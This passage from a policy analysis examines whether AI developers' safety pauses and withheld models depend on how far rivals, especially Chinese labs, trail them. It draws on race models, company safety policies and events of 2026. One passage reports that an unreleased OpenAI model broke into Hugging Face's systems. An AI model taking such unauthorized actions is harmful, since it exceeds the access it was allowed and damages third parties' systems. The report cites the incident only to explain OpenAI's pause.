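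If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because speeding up would help a developer's rivals as much as itself and could not improve its chance of winning. In the earlier model, by contrast, a developer can break a tie with even a tiny cut in safety.

Today's open-weight releases are far from Gan's ideal because developers release models after a delay and keep some research private, so they can still get ahead. The figures of 18 and 69 months are illustrations, based partly on an AI Futures Project scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's model keeps safety effort fixed, so it describes how fast developers go rather than how much effort they put into safety.

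The number of rivals affects safety effort, as does their distance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. A leader with five rivals six months behind may therefore face more pressure to favor speed over safety than a leader with one rival at the same distance.

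*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also wait and learn from a rival's experiments. A close follower may therefore be content to let the leader take the risks instead of trying to overtake it.

### Setting a delay against a lead

Suppose a developer leads its rival by L months and is considering a safety measure that would delay its next release by d months. If the rival's pace of progress doesn't change, the measure would reduce the lead to L − d months.

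The delay can be hard to estimate. In Gan's main scenario, halving the share of computing power spent on research, from 50% to 25%, extends the 18 months to 22.1. The delay is only about four months partly because the total supply of computing power keeps growing.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. A delay shorter than the lowest plausible lead would leave developers ahead, and one longer than the highest plausible lead would use it up. For delays in between, the estimate doesn't determine which would happen. A reasonable forecast in September 2026 put China's lag six months later at between three and a half and ten months. On that forecast, American developers as a group could delay by two months and stay ahead, but they would lose their lead if they delayed by a year. A six-month delay could have either result.

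A probability is more useful within that range. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a logistic curve to turn a capability advantage and the uncertainty around it into a chance of winning. The same curve can be adapted to months:

chance of still being ahead = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L − d)/σ))

Here σ is the average error of the estimated lead divided by 1.39. For a six-month lead:

| Delay | Average error of 1.8 months | Average error of 3.6 months |
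|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 87% |
| 3 months | 91% | 76% |
| 5 months | 68% | 60% |
| 8 months | 18% | 32% |

The simplest forecast of China's lag was off by 1.8 months over six months. The larger error makes a short delay look more dangerous and a long one less so, so the developer has less to base a choice on.

If a developer wants to be at least 90% sure of staying ahead, the longest delay it can accept is about:

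L − 1.6 × average error

If the lead is estimated at six months with an average error of 1.8 months, the longest delay that meets the 90% standard is about three months. If the average error reaches 3.8 months, no delay meets the standard.

Leads between American developers are much shorter. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, OpenAI's best model was 1.6 points ahead of Google DeepMind's, or about 1.4 months at the frontier's recent pace. An average error of just 0.9 months would rule out any delay under the 90% standard. The measured lag can help a government decide whether American developers as a group could delay for a few months and stay ahead, but it is little help to a developer worried about its closest American rival.

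These calculations assume that the rival closes the gap at the leader's former pace. At the slower pace of the Chinese trend line starting with DeepSeek-R1, closing a six-month lead would take almost eight months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that a follower closes the gap faster if it relies little on ideas that spread from the leader, so heavy dependence on distillation would make the lead last longer.

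### What the measured lag leaves out

A rival's lag doesn't show what it intends to do. One developer six months behind may want to sell cheap models, while another may be ready to deploy a dangerous system to get ahead. A rival may also be open to a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the agreement can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

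The value of being first is also missing. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model assumes that firms see enormous value in it, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. That is plausible for a system that could speed up work on its own successors, but less so for an ordinary product release, since many buyers already divide their work among several developers' models. In the Δ/e formula, halving e has the same effect as doubling the lead. If full safety takes a year, a six-month lead supports a safety level of 0.5 at e = 1 and full safety at e = 0.5. Measuring the lag more precisely won't help much if estimates of e differ by a factor of two.

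Finally, some safety work causes no delay or makes the product better. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion tagged *ai arms race* argued that teams have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own. If better methods halve the time full safety takes, the same lead allows twice as much safety, up to the maximum. If a measure causes no delay, a developer can adopt it even with a rival right behind.

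## What developers did about safety while rivals were close

American developers paused training or held back models for safety reasons several times in 2026, while the best Chinese models were about six months behind. Developers can clearly make such decisions with a rival that close. It is much harder to tell whether a longer or shorter lag would have changed those decisions, because the lag was about the same each time and developers faced several other pressures.

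### Competitors in written safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary policy on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Both have made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that could force it to pause.

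The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains three commitments about competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
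| Every competitor that has such a model or soon will can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or "significant". Its competitors also include American developers, whose best models have often been only weeks apart. Even if Chinese developers were two years behind, the first commitment would not apply while OpenAI was close to building a similar model.

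Anthropic's obligations are stricter when a close rival has strong safeguards. If the rival's safeguards are weak, neither of the first two commitments applies, and Anthropic can go ahead if it explains its reasons in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If its argument depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already create, it also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report must then compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, so an estimate of the lag could be used in a formal safety decision.

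According to The Decoder, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the condition about overall risk makes the clause narrower than that.

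OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival releases, not on how far the rival trails the frontier. A developer far behind could trigger it by releasing a dangerous open-weight model, while one a week behind might not trigger it.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may have been such a case. Anthropic's researchers considered its release on 14 August 2026 unsafe because of its hacking skills. Four days later OpenAI announced stricter safeguards and said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. OpenAI may not have considered GLM-5.3 a high-risk model, but it was tightening its requirements when the clause might have let it loosen them.

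The timing of the two policies doesn't show a simple link to the lag either. According to Epoch AI's September data, China was 3.9 months behind when OpenAI published its framework and 6.6 months behind when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

The lags in this table are for Chinese models on or near the date of each decision. All but the last were calculated by applying the look-back method to Epoch AI's September data. The last is ChinaTalk's estimate from December.

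| Decision | Length | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, from February | About four months | 6.6 months |
| The US government makes Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | 18 days for Fable 5 | 6.0 months |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models it plans to deploy, announced 18 August | Two weeks | 5.5 months |
| OpenAI puts its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, August | Until 28 August | 5.5 months |
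| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | Not stated | 5.9 months |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, from late September | Still held back on 18 November | 5.9 months |
| Anthropic delays training its next base model, from November | At least six weeks | 6–7 months |

The details of the August pauses come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the restart date comes from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also stopped much of its research on hacking and on Astra, its next flagship model, until the work could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow model releases.

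The lag was between 5.5 and 7 months when each of these decisions was made. None was made with a rival only one month behind or as much as two years behind, so these cases can't show whether the size of the lag affects developers' decisions, even if the effect is large.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best evidence that a developer will give up a lead. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the decision had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored slightly higher on the ECI than scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had therefore lost most or all of its advantage over OpenAI about six weeks before it released Fable 5. Anthropic may also have limited access to such a large model because it was short of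 computing power, so safety may not explain the whole delay.

The later pauses used up less time. Six weeks is about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months, and the pause probably set Anthropic back by less than that. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company continued its smaller-scale research. Anthropic also kept launching products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Delaying the first stage of training affects customers only when the finished model would have come out, so it is easier to accept than withdrawing a product they already use.

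Outsiders can't fully verify the November delay. Tech Trenches, a critic of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

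### Incidents, regulators and public pressure

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's August measures. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July, and there was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, as saying the pause would last "as long as it takes to get there", meaning to meet the new requirements. She didn't mention how far behind any rival was.

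The break-in and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 happened in the same month, so it is hard to separate their effects on OpenAI's decision to pause part of its training. K3 came out on 16 July and cut China's look-back lag from 7.1 months to 4.4. OpenAI had paused within five weeks. Even if closer rivals always make developers less careful, and K3 therefore made OpenAI less willing to pause, the break-in could easily have outweighed that effect.

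Developers also had reasons to worry about regulators. The June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. The government imposed the suspension, so it isn't evidence of how Anthropic responds to rivals. But developers learned from it that officials could remove a product overnight, so pausing voluntarily may have seemed less damaging.

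Public concern was also growing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, links it to the summer's hacking incidents and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and raised about $81 billion when it did so on 19 November. When it announced the training delay 11 days later, its shares closed 15.9% higher. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may not have caused the rise, but investors evidently didn't treat it as a serious loss.

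The November delay is the clearest case of a developer weighing a pause against its lead. Amodei said no incident had caused it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. This suggests he considered Anthropic's lead when choosing the length of the delay, though he may have mentioned these gaps only to show how much the company was giving up.

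Amodei presented the delay as a choice, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have applied its written clause. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it considered this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it.

Close rivals can also copy each other's safety measures. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Amodei describes one way this works in a passage quoted in TheZvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. TheZvi objects that Anthropic's approach also encourages rivals to build more capable systems faster, so better practices may not make up for the added danger.

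### Amodei's limit and Qian's reply

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argues that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than the lead, he writes, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to widen the lead to give democracies "breathing room" for safety work.

He had made a similar argument in February 2025. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* summarises his proposal, which was to keep a two-year lead over China through export controls and use part of that time for safeguards. By November 2026 he put the lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and Anthropic still chose to delay. A short pause evidently does not require a two-year lead, though such a lead might allow a much longer pause.

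Qian replies that nobody seems to know how large the lead would have to be. People in Washington who wanted to get further ahead before slowing down had no clear answer when she asked them. She thinks their implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which would let them postpone regulation forever.

In her view, perceived threats matter more than the measured gap. Epoch AI's index has consistently shown China behind, yet many Americans believe it is catching up or winning. She traces this belief to arguments about talent, electricity, data, commercial success, use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. She argues that many of these have little to do with progress at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. And of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at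 American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

President Trump's position fits Qian's account. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he opposed slowing down even though he said the United States was ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI wins". Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, similarly observe that almost every serious proposal to restrict American AI companies meets the objection that it would help China. Qian's evidence from Washington consists of conversations, so it can't show how many officials would change their minds if the lead grew.

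Amodei and Qian could both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. The lead affects how long American developers could slow down before a rival passed them, while beliefs about China affect whether politicians would let them.

Amodei's limit may also be too strict, because it assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace while American ones slowed. ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to slow too. It concludes that limiting American developers' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate without an agreement with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to decide it.

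One of OpenAI's new safeguards gives a rough idea of the cost. Its closer monitoring of training adds about 20% to the computing power needed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. At 3.25 months of lead per doubling of computing power, the rate implied by IFP's estimate, the cost in lead time would be:

3.25 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 0.9 months

This estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI requires the monitoring only for its most capable training runs, not for all its computing. The conversion rate is also rough. Even so, a safeguard whose overhead sounds large as a percentage may shorten a six-month lead by less than a month.

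Developers still want their rivals to accept the same constraints. Amodei has proposed a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI wants shared safety thresholds so that cautious companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage, and says it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. These proposals suggest that competition limits what developers will do alone. They could also benefit large developers, which can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than small ones.

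### Staff, computing power and testing time

The available figures on safety spending don't form a time series. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to teams working on compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Nobody can compare this shift with changes in the lag without knowing the size of those teams before and after it, and in earlier years.

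Counting safety staff by team can also mislead. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. A count of that team's members would fall to zero even if the same people continued the same work elsewhere. That month OpenAI said it was increasing the computing power it uses to understand how its systems reason and act, but a percentage increase is hard to interpret without a baseline.

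Some security spending protects both the public and a developer's lead over its rivals. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal. A close rival could make a developer spend more on this kind of security and less on testing whether its models are safe, and a combined total would not show this change.

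Evidence on testing time is limited. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. By then, China's look-back lag had fallen to about four months, from 18 in September 2024, so the shorter reviews are consistent with closer rivals reducing safety effort. But OpenAI was also using automated tests, which could have made reviews faster without making them worse.

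The closest comparable figure for Chinese developers is total staff. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian. If both companies assigned the same share of staff to safety, Anthropic would have about 20 times as many safety workers, but DeepSeek's share could be much higher or lower.

Tests of finished models give indirect evidence of what developers did about safety. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model was worse at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons than any other model Anthropic had tested. This claim comes from a competitor, and a poor result doesn't show whether the developer spent little on safety or its safety work failed.

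### Data that would allow a test

A proper test needs figures for each developer over several years. Suppose safety effort is the share of computing power and staff time that developer i gives to safety in quarter t. A simple statistical model would be:

effort(i, t) = a(i) + c(t) + β × lead(i, t − 1) + δ × incidents(i, t − 1) + error

Here a(i) captures lasting differences between developers, and c(t) captures anything that affects all of them in the same quarter, such as a new law or a general rise in public concern. A positive β means developers put more effort into safety when their lead is longer, and a negative β means they put in more when rivals are close. The model uses the previous quarter's lead because a pause can shorten the lead, so using the same quarter's lead would confuse cause and effect.

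This model can't use China's lag behind the American frontier to measure a developer's lead, because that lag is the same for every American developer in a given quarter and c(t) would absorb its effect. The test needs each developer's own lead over its nearest rival, counting American rivals. The result would still be imprecise, because three developers followed for three years provide only 36 quarterly observations.

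Researchers could also study sudden releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, each of which cut China's look-back lag by about three months in a day. If they had developers' testing schedules from just before each release, they could check whether the developers then shortened their tests or moved up their own release dates. They would also need a record of security incidents, because K3's release and the Hugging Face break-in both happened in July 2026.

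Collecting these data would require access to internal records. Anthropic gave some access in 2026 to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined internal data, interviewed staff and used both to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept could record planned and actual training dates, testing time and safety staffing in the same way each quarter.
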